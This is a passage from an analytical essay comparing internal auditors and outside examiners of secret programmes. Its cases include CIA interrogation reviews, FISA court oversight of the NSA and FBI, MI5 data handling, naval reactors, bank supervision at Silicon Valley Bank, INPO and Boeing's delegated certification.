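When Congress considered a stronger inspector general for the CIA in 1988, some people feared for the agency's secrets. In *Establishment of an Inspector General at the Central Intelligence Agency*, Bowsher (1988), the head of the GAO, told a Senate committee that he knew of no agency where an inspector general had weakened security. At the same hearing, June Gibbs Brown, the Pentagon's inspector general, said that her office had sometimes waited too long for access but had always eventually obtained what it needed. The Secretary of Defense could use a national-security exception to block her audits but would have had to explain the decision to Congress, and no Secretary had yet done so.

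Later disputes followed a similar pattern, with agencies more often delaying access than refusing it outright. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "'All' Means 'All'"* (2015) describes a long dispute between the FBI and the Justice Department's inspector general. Brian led the Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group that favours stronger inspectors general. The Inspector General Act grants inspectors general access to "all records", and for years the FBI handed over even very sensitive ones. Its lawyers then began to argue that laws protecting particular kinds of information, such as grand jury evidence and wiretaps, overrode the Act.

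The attorney general or the deputy attorney general eventually approved access in several disputed cases. But the inspector general had to ask permission from officials in the department he was examining, which delayed several investigations, including one into the FBI's demands for telephone and bank records. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general complained to Congress about such restrictions at three agencies. In July 2015 the Justice Department's lawyers largely took the FBI's side. The Internal Revenue Service soon cited their opinion in refusing a request from its own inspector general.

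Congress settled most of the argument with a law in December 2016, though the national-security exception remains. The law lets inspectors general obtain records despite other confidentiality rules, unless a statute expressly limits their access.

Inspectors general won these disputes largely because Congress backed them. The Peace Corps inspector general got access to restricted reports of sexual assault only after two years, two congressional hearings, bad press and a hold on the nomination of the agency's director. The Drug Enforcement Administration released disputed records shortly after Congress banned the use of funds to withhold them. Even with full access, inspectors general can only recommend reforms. *Protecting Rights from Within* points out that they rely on agencies and Congress to carry out those reforms.

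### The Navy's reactor programme

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors in submarines and ships since the 1950s. Much of the technology is secret, and the Navy largely regulates the reactors itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants, does not license them. In more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation, the Navy has reported no reactor accident that harmed people or released damaging amounts of radioactivity. This record is probably the best case for internal checks on a dangerous secret technology.

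One qualification to this record is the submarine Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry judged that flooding had probably led to a reactor shutdown, which left the boat without the power to drive itself to the surface. The reactor did not cause a radiation accident, but its shutdown may have contributed to the deaths.

The Americans' good record must come from how they organised their programme, because the Soviet navy also had secrecy and self-regulation, yet it had fatal reactor accidents. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks, and an explosion during the refuelling of another submarine in 1985 killed ten people.

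Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the US naval nuclear propulsion programme and ran it for more than 30 years. A presidential order in 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, set the director's term at eight years, far longer than a normal military posting. The director holds positions in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. A director who approves a bad design is therefore likely to still be in the job when it fails, and can't easily blame another office.

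The programme also separates the people who check from the people they check, though they all belong to the same government. Its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters, not to local managers. Teams from outside the ship regularly examine each crew. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's cooling water and invented the results, and it removed the captain. In 2014 a sailor reported cheating on qualification exams at a training site, and the Navy expelled dozens of people from the programme. Both cases show that bad practices can develop despite these safeguards, and that insiders can uncover and punish them.

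Reactors are easier to oversee because their temperature, pressure and radiation can be measured, and engineers know from decades of experience what the readings should be. A supervisor can therefore produce the "hard" evidence that makes collusion more difficult. A serious accident would also be difficult to hide and very damaging to the Navy, since foreign governments could close their ports to its ships. The NSA faced no similar pressure to avoid intercepting the wrong person's call, because that person would probably never know.

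The programme also had some outside review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed new reactor designs as an adviser, and the GAO examined the programme's land-based sites and in 1991 reported finding no significant deficiencies. Rickover's own conduct suggests why outside checks still mattered. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, which built the submarines. Nobody has shown which of these features was essential, so an organisation that copied only the self-regulation would have little reason to expect the same results.

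### Which cases become known

Failures that become public are not a fair sample of what internal auditors do. Suppose that 1,000 serious faults occur in secret programmes over several decades. If insiders quietly fix 900 of them and one in five of the rest becomes public, the public learns of 20 scandals. If insiders fix only 500 and one in 25 of the rest becomes public, the public still learns of 20, although the auditors are far better in the first case.

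Successful internal checks leave little public record. Brenner's office corrected errors in the list of monitored phone numbers in 2005, but the public could read about it only years later, because of a congressional order and a lawsuit over a much larger controversy. The most complete failures are also missing from the record, because nobody has noticed them. The known cases could therefore make internal checks look either better or worse than they are.

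The way these cases came to light may also make outsiders look better at finding faults than they are. A newspaper exposed Stellarwind, a contractor leaked the NSA's count, and Congress and the press drew attention to the reconnaissance office's reserve. Such cases usually become public only through outsiders, so outsiders nearly always appear at the end of the known ones. This doesn't show that they would have found the faults if they had been in charge of checking from the start.

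Picking successes creates the same problem. People cite the naval reactor programme because its record is good, and might not have heard of an equally well-designed programme that was unlucky. The cases can still show that a particular failure is possible, such as a correct warning never reaching the person who needs it, but not how often it happens.

Estimating how many faults internal auditors miss would require choosing programmes at random, before knowing how they turned out, and comparing the auditors' findings with those of a thorough second examination. The GAO came closest in 1989, when it sampled about 30 programmes, but it was testing whether the Pentagon followed its oversight rules and did not count the faults that the Pentagon's own auditors had missed.

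## Case histories of outsiders admitted to secret government programmes

The CIA's inspector general and a Senate committee both examined at length the agency's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects from 2002 to 2009, which allows a close comparison of insiders and outsiders. The CIA held at least 119 people at secret sites abroad. In August 2002 the Justice Department advised the agency that ten coercive techniques were legal. One was waterboarding, in which an interrogator straps a prisoner down and pours water over a cloth on his face, so that he feels he is drowning.

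### The inspector general's review and the Senate's study

The CIA inspector general's office learned of the programme in November 2002 from the agency's head of operations, after a prisoner had died, probably of cold. In January 2003 the same official reported that staff had used unauthorised techniques on another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Other employees separately raised human rights concerns. The office opened a review with a team of 12. According to the office's *Procedures and Resources*, the team received more than 38,000 pages of documents, held more than 100 interviews and visited the interrogation sites.

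The CIA Office of Inspector General completed *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* in May 2004. Some of the report's best evidence came from 92 videotapes. A lawyer from the CIA's general counsel's office had watched them in late 2002 and reported that the interrogators had followed the Justice Department's guidance. The Inspector General's staff watched the tapes in May 2003 and counted 83 uses of the waterboard. They saw interrogators continuously pouring large volumes of water, although the Justice Department had approved only a small, controlled amount. They also compared the tapes with written logs and found a 21-hour gap in the tapes that included two waterboard sessions.

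The lawyer and the inspector general's staff all worked for the CIA and had the same tapes. Their results probably differed partly because the lawyer's office had led the effort to get the techniques approved and was in effect checking its own advice, while the inspector general had no such stake.

The team also learned that an officer had threatened al-Nashiri with an unloaded handgun and a power drill, and that staff elsewhere had staged mock executions. Newly arrived colleagues had reported the gun and the drill to headquarters. In passages quoted in The Torture Database's *Special Review*, the inspector general concluded that staff had used "inhumane" and undocumented techniques and that the CIA had given them too little guidance, especially early on. But he credited the programme with intelligence that had helped catch terrorists, and thought it was hard to measure how effective particular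 techniques were.

The full Senate Intelligence Committee first heard about the CIA's interrogation techniques in September 2006, hours before President Bush disclosed the agency's secret prisons. Until then the CIA had briefed only the committee's chair and vice chair. Bob Graham, then the chairman, asked further questions in 2002 but left the committee without getting answers. *CIA Torture Report*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes CIA emails about how to get "off the hook on the cheap".

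In December 2007 The New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed interrogation tapes in 2005. The agency's director assured the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables from the sites were an adequate substitute, and let its staff read them. After months of reading, the staff found that the interrogations had been far harsher than the CIA had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study, its chair recalled in a 2014 speech (Feinstein (2014), in *Feinstein Statement on Intel Committee's CIA Detention, Interrogation Report*).

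| | Inspector general's review | Senate committee's study |
|---|---|---|
| Began | January 2003, with the programme running | March 2009, after the programme had ended |
| Finished | May 2004 | December 2012 |
| Records | More than 38,000 pages | More than 6 million pages |
| Interviews | More than 100 | None of its own |
| Interrogation tapes | Watched them | Could not, because the CIA had destroyed them |
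| Public release | August 2009, with redactions | December 2014, in a summary of about 500 pages |

The committee did no interviews because the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation. Talking to the committee might have increased a person's legal risk, and the CIA would not order its staff to take part. The foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) acknowledges that the committee's staff relied instead on interviews that the inspector general and the CIA's historians had already done. The inspector general's notes were also the best surviving check on what the tapes had shown. Without an internal auditor in 2003, the committee's staff would have had much less evidence in 2009.

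The committee tested the CIA's claims of success much more thoroughly than the inspector general had. Its staff picked 20 examples of terrorists caught and plots stopped that the CIA had given to the White House, Congress and the Justice Department, and traced each one through the records. They concluded that none held up, because the crucial information had come from elsewhere, the prisoner's information had played no part, or the plot had never been a real threat. Feinstein (2014) announced these findings in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* on the day of publication. The committee also found that at least 26 of the 119 prisoners did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention, and that the agency had misled many of its overseers, including its inspector general.

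The charge that the CIA obstructed its inspector general is contested. *Findings, Conclusions and Areas of Dispute Between the SSCI Report, the Minority* (Bennett, Poplin and Bissell, 2014) sets out the arguments. According to the committee, CIA staff gave the inspector general inaccurate information, one director asked him to hold off on new reviews, and another ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's own office in 2007. Dissenting Republican senators replied that the inspector general had repeatedly certified that he had full access and had never complained of obstruction. The CIA admitted that it had failed to correct two factual errors for the 2004 review.

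The certificates are weak evidence, since an auditor who receives false information may not realise it. Two uncorrected errors are also weak evidence of a campaign to deceive the inspector general. The inquiry into his office seems more worrying, whatever the director's motive, because it could make an inspector general hesitate to open another case. The CIA said that the inquiry did not stop his work and that he adopted some of the changes it led to.

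Congress had given the CIA's inspector general a legal footing in 1989, after the Iran-Contra scandal, partly to protect the office from this kind of pressure. Radsan (2010), in *One Lantern in the Darkest Night*, written with Ryan Check, questioned whether this had done much to keep the agency within the law, and pointed out that journalists had often uncovered the scandals first. But the older arrangement had an obvious weakness, which Floyd Paseman, a CIA officer, discovered when he told an inspector general in confidence that his boss might be stealing government property. The inspector general was an old friend of the boss, who soon knew about the conversation.

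### The CIA's reply, and what changed

The CIA (2013) conceded much of the Senate's case. It agreed that it had been unprepared, had detained some people on a flawed reading of its legal powers, had let contractors assess the techniques they had helped design, and had never properly studied whether the techniques worked.

The CIA rejected the conclusion that the programme had produced no unique intelligence. Its reviewers, who had no decision-making role in the programme, examined the same 20 examples. They judged that the agency had described 11 accurately throughout, had been imprecise or mistaken about eight, and had repeatedly misdescribed one. They also criticised the committee for working only from documents and for misunderstanding how analysts use intelligence.

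The committee and the CIA both had ample access to the records but still disagreed, partly because they were answering different questions. The committee asked whether coercion had produced information that was otherwise unavailable. The CIA defended the information as valuable and said nobody could know whether gentler methods would have produced it. Neither group was neutral. The CIA was judging itself, and the committee's Republicans had withdrawn from the study in 2009, leaving the majority's staff to write it. The committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6.

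The inspector general's review reached the CIA's leaders while they could still change the programme. But they had begun issuing formal rules in January 2003, and the agency last used the waterboard that March, so it is hard to say how much the review changed. The programme continued for almost five years after the review. The public saw the review only because the ACLU, a civil liberties group, requested it under freedom of information law. The CIA released it on 24 August 2009, according to a document collection at the City University of New York. On the same day, the attorney general widened the criminal investigation, which ended in 2012 without charges over the treatment of prisoners.

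The Senate's study came too late to protect any of the prisoners. President Obama had already banned the techniques in January 2009, but a later president could have reversed the ban. In 2015, a year after the committee published its summary, Congress wrote the restrictions into law. A secret report by an internal auditor would have been very unlikely to lead to that law.

Neither examination led to much punishment. The CIA reviewed the conduct of 30 people between 2003 and 2012 and sanctioned 16 of them. After the prisoner's death in 2002, an internal board recommended punishing the most junior officer involved. Managers overturned the recommendation and did not examine their own part in the death. The CIA later called this an error.

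### The dispute over the committee's computers

The committee wanted to read the records in its own offices. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read them in a building it leased in Virginia, and that contractors read every document before the staff saw it. The CIA provided millions of documents without an index. The two sides agreed that the staff would work on a separate network, which CIA technicians could enter only to maintain it.

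In 2010 the CIA twice removed documents it had already supplied, about 920 documents or pages in total. It first denied this, then blamed its technicians, then the White House, and finally apologised. In the remaining files, the staff found drafts of the "Panetta Review", summaries that CIA employees had written for their director. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged serious wrongdoing, including points the CIA later disputed in its official reply. The staff took a printed portion to the Senate for safekeeping.

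In January 2014 the CIA searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the drafts. The agency's acting general counsel then reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and his name appears in the study more than 1,600 times.

The CIA's own inspector general, David Buckley, took the committee's side on most points. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, that three of them had not been candid about it, and that the accusation against the Senate staff had no sound factual basis. Buckley finished within six months. CIA director John Brennan apologised, as PBS reported, and set up a board to decide on discipline.

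The board consisted of a former senator, a former White House lawyer and three senior CIA officers. It cleared all five employees, and the CIA (2015) accepted its conclusions. The board thought the employees had acted reasonably in investigating a possible security breach, because no formal agreement covered what to do in that case. This was a fair point, since the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes an understanding set out in letters but no signed memorandum on access to the network. The Senate staff also saw a warning to expect no privacy each time they logged in.

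The people under examination controlled the building and the computers, and could read the examiners' notes. A committee of Congress had enough standing to protest publicly and survive the accusation, but a small audit firm might have given up. The lesson is to agree in writing, before work starts, on who may look at an outside examiner's files and who investigates a suspected breach.

### The surveillance court

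Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide whether the government may conduct certain kinds of surveillance for intelligence purposes. Its judges have life tenure, can read highly classified evidence and, unlike a Senate committee, can refuse permission. But they usually hear only from the government, and they have no investigators of their own to check what it tells them.

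In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court took over supervision of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which had begun under a programme President Bush authorised in 2001. The judges let the agency keep collecting almost everyone's records on condition that analysts searched them only with phone numbers that had a reasonable, documented link to terrorism. The court renewed its permission about every three months.

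The NSA broke this condition from the start. Each day it automatically compared new records with an "alert list" of numbers. It had told the court about the list but had wrongly said that the numbers on it met the standard. In January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers did. Justice Department lawyers realised this after a briefing at the NSA and told the court.

Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The NSA had explained that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system, which suggests confusion more than a plan to deceive. Walton ordered the agency to seek the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies, and the restriction lasted for months. The court acted firmly once it knew about the problem, but it had approved the system for almost three years based on an inaccurate description.

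The case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, exposed the same weakness. The FBI suspected Page of working with Russia, and between October 2016 and June 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor him. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the agency, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

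Horowitz's team examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people, whereas the judges had seen only the applications. The government later conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked a sufficient basis. Horowitz did not find documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but he found the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory.

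His office then examined 29 other applications to see whether the FBI had kept the required file of evidence supporting each factual statement. The FBI could not find the file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The government later judged that only a few of the errors were material, so the Page applications may have been unusually bad. But the review also showed that routine checks had caught so little because the FBI's field offices knew in advance which applications the Justice Department's lawyers would check, and had time to assemble the evidence.

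Horowitz found the fault as an insider, and the court, an outsider, had the power to act on it. After his report, the court demanded new safeguards from the FBI. It also barred officials under disciplinary review for their work on such applications from taking part in new ones.

### MI5's stored data

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, intercepts communications under warrants. The law requires it to limit who can see and copy the material, and to delete it once there is no reason to keep it. A minister signs each warrant, and since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 came into force, a senior judge must usually approve it too. These judges work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose inspectors also visit MI5.

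MI5 kept some of this material in a computer system where it had lost proper control over copying and deletion. People inside MI5 had known about the risks for years, and senior managers had discussed them, but MI5 did not tell the commissioner until February 2019. Adrian Fulford, then commissioner, called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". He sent inspectors in within weeks and demanded stronger proof of compliance before his judges would approve further warrants.

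The public learned the details when Liberty, a human rights group, obtained documents through a lawsuit. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019. It also found that the Home Office had received warnings from 2016 onward and should have asked more questions. Ministers had kept signing warrants because they assumed the safeguards worked.

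The commissioner's inspectors had always had legal access to MI5, and had visited without finding the problem. They mostly checked whether MI5 had justified its warrants, but the problem was in how MI5 handled the data afterwards. Wide legal access is of little help to an inspector who doesn't know which system to look at. To its credit, MI5 did eventually report the problem itself, without a leak forcing it to.

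### The nuclear weapons safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board examines the plants where the US Department of Energy makes, stores and dismantles nuclear weapons. It does not cover the Navy's reactor programme. Congress created the board in 1988, after the department and its predecessors had overseen their own safety for decades. The board has up to five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, and a technical staff of roughly 100. The staff hold security clearances, and some work permanently at the most important sites.

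The board can make formal recommendations, to which the Secretary of Energy must reply publicly, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It also publishes letters, technical reports and regular notes from its staff at the sites. These leave out classified details, including how to build a weapon, but can describe problems such as a failed ventilation system or workers breaking a handling rule.

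In 2009, for example, the board warned about the plutonium building at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The laboratory's own safety analysis had already estimated that a fire after a severe earthquake could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose, but the department had approved the analysis anyway. The board made the risk public and obliged the Secretary to respond. The laboratory then reduced the amount of material at risk and strengthened the building.

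In May 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access. It let officials withhold documents written before a decision was final, restricted which facilities the board could examine, and required contractors to go through the department before answering the board's requests. The department said it wanted to clarify roles and speak with one voice. The board objected that the order conflicted with the law and would slow its work, and it held public hearings. Congress strengthened the board's right of access in December 2019, and the department revised the order in 2020. In 2022 the department and the board signed an agreement on working together.

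The department was trying to decide which matters were the board's business. Secrecy was not the main issue, because the board's staff already had clearances. The board kept most of its access because it could complain openly to a Congress that was willing to change the law.

### The limits on GAO access

The GAO has been less successful with the CIA. It audited some of the agency's spending from the late 1940s and tried to examine the results of the CIA's programmes from 1959. It gave up in 1962 because the CIA would not share enough information. Hinton (2001), in *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities*, told a House hearing that the GAO had not actively audited the agency since then.

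The law gives the GAO a broad right to federal records, but the GAO cannot examine the CIA's "unvouchered" spending, which the director alone certifies, or sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence. The CIA has gone further and argued that Congress meant its two intelligence committees to be the agency's only congressional overseers.

There are serious reasons for strict limits. Foreign agents can die if someone reveals their names, and foreign governments may stop cooperating if they think too many Americans know about their help. The GAO works for many committees of Congress, so an audit could spread secrets well beyond the small group that normally receives them. The intelligence committees have cleared staff, secure rooms and experience in handling such material.

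But the CIA's refusals did not follow this logic closely. Hinton said the refusals had nothing to do with how highly classified the material was, and that many GAO staff held the necessary clearances. The agency tended to help with requests it saw as seeking information and to refuse those it saw as oversight. It readily briefed the GAO on threats from biological weapons and drug traffickers, but refused to say how many classified computer systems it had or to discuss its general method for producing intelligence estimates. Officials in three other departments said the CIA had asked them not to cooperate either.

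The Pentagon has been more open. In 2010 it issued a directive that admits GAO staff to special access programmes if they have the right clearance and the Pentagon's office for such programmes agrees. The office decides after consulting senior members of a defence or intelligence committee. FAS's *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* reports that the White House was then threatening to veto a bill that would have given the GAO a similar role across the intelligence agencies. The GAO had already published many reports on the Pentagon's most secret programmes, including the two reviews of how well the Pentagon monitored them. This record suggests that outside auditors can work on very sensitive programmes without exposing them, although weapons programmes may have fewer foreign sources to protect than the CIA does.

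In a compromise in late 2010, Congress left the Director of National Intelligence to write the rules on GAO access. Under the resulting directive, agencies must generally cooperate with the GAO but can withhold much of the information about their core intelligence work. Hinton had blamed Congress as well as the CIA for the lack of audits, since the intelligence committees rarely asked for any, which suggests that an outside auditor needs a powerful client who wants its findings.

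### Why some outsiders found more than others

The outsiders who learned most worked from records that people had made for their own use at the time. The Senate's staff read cables and emails, and the safety board's staff can walk through the plant. The surveillance court and the ministers who signed MI5's warrants learned less from documents that the agencies had written to get their approval. Clearance explains little of this difference, because all of them were entitled to see secrets.

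A modest power to choose what to check might have helped the court a great deal. Only about 11% of the numbers on the NSA's alert list met the legal standard. If a court official had picked two numbers at random and asked for the justification, there was about a 1% chance that both would have passed. The court knew the list existed, and this check would have exposed almost nobody to new secrets. A similar check would not have worked as well on the Page applications, where the worst faults were omissions. Finding omissions requires reading the underlying file and talking to the people who know what is missing from it.

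Examiners could be independent even when they worked for the department or agency they were examining. Horowitz worked for the department that contains the FBI, and the CIA's inspectors general worked for the CIA, yet they uncovered faults that judges and senators had missed. They had legal protection, no part in running the programmes, and access to both files and people. They were weaker at getting others to act, and outsiders often made up for this.

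Most of the outsiders also needed a tip. The Senate's investigation grew out of a newspaper story, the court heard about the alert list from government lawyers, and MI5 reported itself. The safety board relies less on tips because some of its staff work at the sites all year, but that requires a permanent budget and enough cleared engineers. An outside body without staff on site depends heavily on insiders who notice faults and feel free to report them.

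## Confidential inspection of banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers

Several American industries have had inspectors working inside private companies for decades. Bank examiners work for the government, nuclear plant inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations work for the industry, and many of the people who certify Boeing's aircraft work for Boeing. All of them see commercial secrets and must protect them.

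### How bank examiners work

A US bank cannot refuse an examination. Federal law gives examiners access to its records and staff, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. The Federal Reserve, which is the central bank and one of the main bank supervisors, assigns a dedicated team to each of the larger banks. The team meets managers regularly and reads the bank's internal risk reports. It also takes part in "horizontal" examinations, in which supervisors ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers.

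The path from a fault to a penalty has five steps:

1. Examiners study one subject, such as liquidity (the bank's ability to pay customers who want their money back), and send the bank a letter with their conclusions.
2. The letter lists serious faults as formal findings. A "matter requiring attention" is the ordinary kind, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. Each finding stays open until the examiners accept that the bank has fixed the fault.
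3. Supervisors rate the bank, normally once a year. They grade the parent company of a large bank on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.
4. A grade of "Deficient-1" in any of these creates a presumption that supervisors will take informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank promises specific repairs.
5. If that fails, supervisors can issue formal orders, impose fines and remove executives.

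Formal orders are usually public, but almost everything before them is secret by law, and the bank itself may not reveal its ratings. This is sensible because if supervisors announced that a bank might run short of cash, its customers would rush to withdraw their money and could cause the failure the supervisors feared.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of technology start-ups, mostly in accounts too large for federal deposit insurance to cover in full. It roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and California's bank regulator closed the bank the next day.

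The Federal Reserve then released examination records that it normally keeps secret. According to the *Preface* (2023) to its review, the exceptional nature of the events justified this. The records show that the bank had 31 open findings and that supervisors had known about its main weaknesses for more than a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent |
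| Late 2021 | Supervisors consider a "Deficient-1" grade for governance but decide they need more evidence |
| May 2022 | Examiners issue urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Supervisors give the "Deficient-1" grade and soon plan a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Examiners issue a finding on how the bank models interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | A memo warns senior officials that liquidity is the bank's greatest exposure in a recession, after net client outflows of $49 billion that year |
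| March 2023 | The bank fails with the memorandum of understanding still in draft |

In terms of F × R × A, the examiners found and reported a great deal, but little action followed. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. They were also reluctant to overturn a satisfactory rating that colleagues had given only months before. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. The later memorandum needed input from the San Francisco supervisors, two groups of officials in Washington and the California regulator. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* criticises an approach that emphasised consensus and had supervisors keep gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated.

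There were also too few examiners. The hours they spent on the bank fell between 2017 and 2019 while it was growing quickly. In March 2021 the San Francisco supervisors asked for enough staff to make a team of 20. Washington approved the request, but the team had only 15 full-time members in December 2022.

A witness affiliated with the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, drew a different lesson in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023). The witness argued that examination had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners should concentrate on core financial risks. Banks have an interest in fewer findings, but the list of 31 gives the argument some support. About a dozen concerned computer systems, data and access controls, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But the findings on liquidity and on the board were directly relevant, so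 poor targeting is at most part of the explanation.

Examiners rely partly on a bank's internal audit department to learn what is happening in the bank. In 2022 they found that this bank's department had not properly covered the bank's risk function and was "not fully effective". A weak internal audit deprives outside examiners of information, so the two kinds of check are less independent than they look.

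The Washington staff who graded the San Francisco supervisors every year did no better. In 2022 they rated the supervisors' work on large banks "Strong" and praised the "superior ability" of the team assigned to Silicon Valley Bank. Some of them also took part in the supervision they were grading.

There were similar cases before Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve cites its inspector general's 2011 review of 35 failed banks, which found that many examiners had identified the key risks but had not acted strongly enough in time. Because the review covered only failed banks, it can't show how often examiners prevent a failure. Even at Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had closed 23 of the 54 findings they had issued since 2019. But the inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) again concluded that supervision had not kept up with the bank's risks.

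Secrecy probably made delay easier, because no investor or journalist could ask why a bank that supervisors had graded deficient in August still faced no enforcement action in March. Examiners' powers also depend on the government's willingness to use them. In 2025 supervisors cancelled or narrowed some examinations and issued fewer formal notices, industry executives told Reuters (*US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace*, 2025).

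### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Later that year the companies that run American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026.

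INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, some of them plant employees on loan for 18 to 24 months. It also expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. For a full review, INPO sends roughly 18 to 25 experts to a plant. They watch the staff at work, test operating crews in a simulator and compare what they see with standards that often exceed the legal minimum. A smaller team visits midway between full reviews. INPO also analyses performance data from every plant between visits, so that it can step in when a plant's performance starts to decline.

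Each plant gets a score from 1 to 5, which its chief executive hears at a closing meeting. Members may not pass the reports to outsiders and should avoid using them in lawsuits. These rules make it easier for a plant's staff to admit problems, and they let a visiting engineer write frankly about another company. They also prevent people who live near a plant from learning its score.

INPO's members take it very seriously, although it has no legal power over them. One reason is that each company depends on the others' safety. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them and lead the NRC to impose costly new rules on every operator. INPO can also take a complaint to a company's chief executive, then to its board, and, as a last step, suspend the company's membership.

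The scores matter financially because they can affect a plant's insurance. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the nuclear companies, which checks them for problems that might affect whether it can cover a plant. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020) describes NEIL as underwriting essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities. The NRC requires plants to carry this insurance, so a plant that lost its cover would have few alternatives.

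The NRC also gives plants a more direct reason to heed INPO, because it has its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the managers to report it, and must make sure the NRC finds out if they don't. The NRC uses some of INPO's data and can watch some evaluations if the plant agrees. INPO insists it doesn't replace the regulator.

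The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO needed the regulator's support. INPO probably knew more about the company's management than the NRC did, but it had privately criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988.

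INPO and the NRC can both miss the same fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressurised water. The damage had developed over years, while INPO visited the plant and NRC inspectors worked on site. The following year INPO started a programme of reviews for this kind of leak.

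Plants have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the 1980s, and INPO attributes much of the improvement to self-regulation. It may be right, but equipment improved and public regulation became stricter over the same period, and there is no comparable group of American plants without INPO oversight. INPO's governance is also a reason for some caution, because according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its board consists of utility executives, with an advisory council of mostly outside experts. INPO is therefore a confidential third-party auditor that a single plant's managers can't control, but for the industry as a whole it is closer to internal audit.

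### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design, but it has never had enough engineers to check all the details. The law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing could act for the FAA, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and decided their promotions.

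Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers understand its aircraft better than most government inspectors could, and they are there while the design is still changing. No large US passenger airline had a fatal crash between early 2009 and the end of 2018, a period when the FAA relied heavily on delegation. Design is only one part of airline safety, but this record suggests that delegation can work.

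The 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019 the sensor gave false readings, the software activated repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

According to a passage quoted by AirInsight, investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that some of Boeing's authorised representatives, as these employees are called, had failed to disclose important information to the FAA. One had asked colleagues in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of the software, the problems that later caused the crashes. Boeing didn't change the design adequately, and the representative didn't take the concerns to the FAA, which had the power to stop the aircraft.

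The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also examined an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. Of the representatives who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these results more than a year before the first crash, but the survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision.

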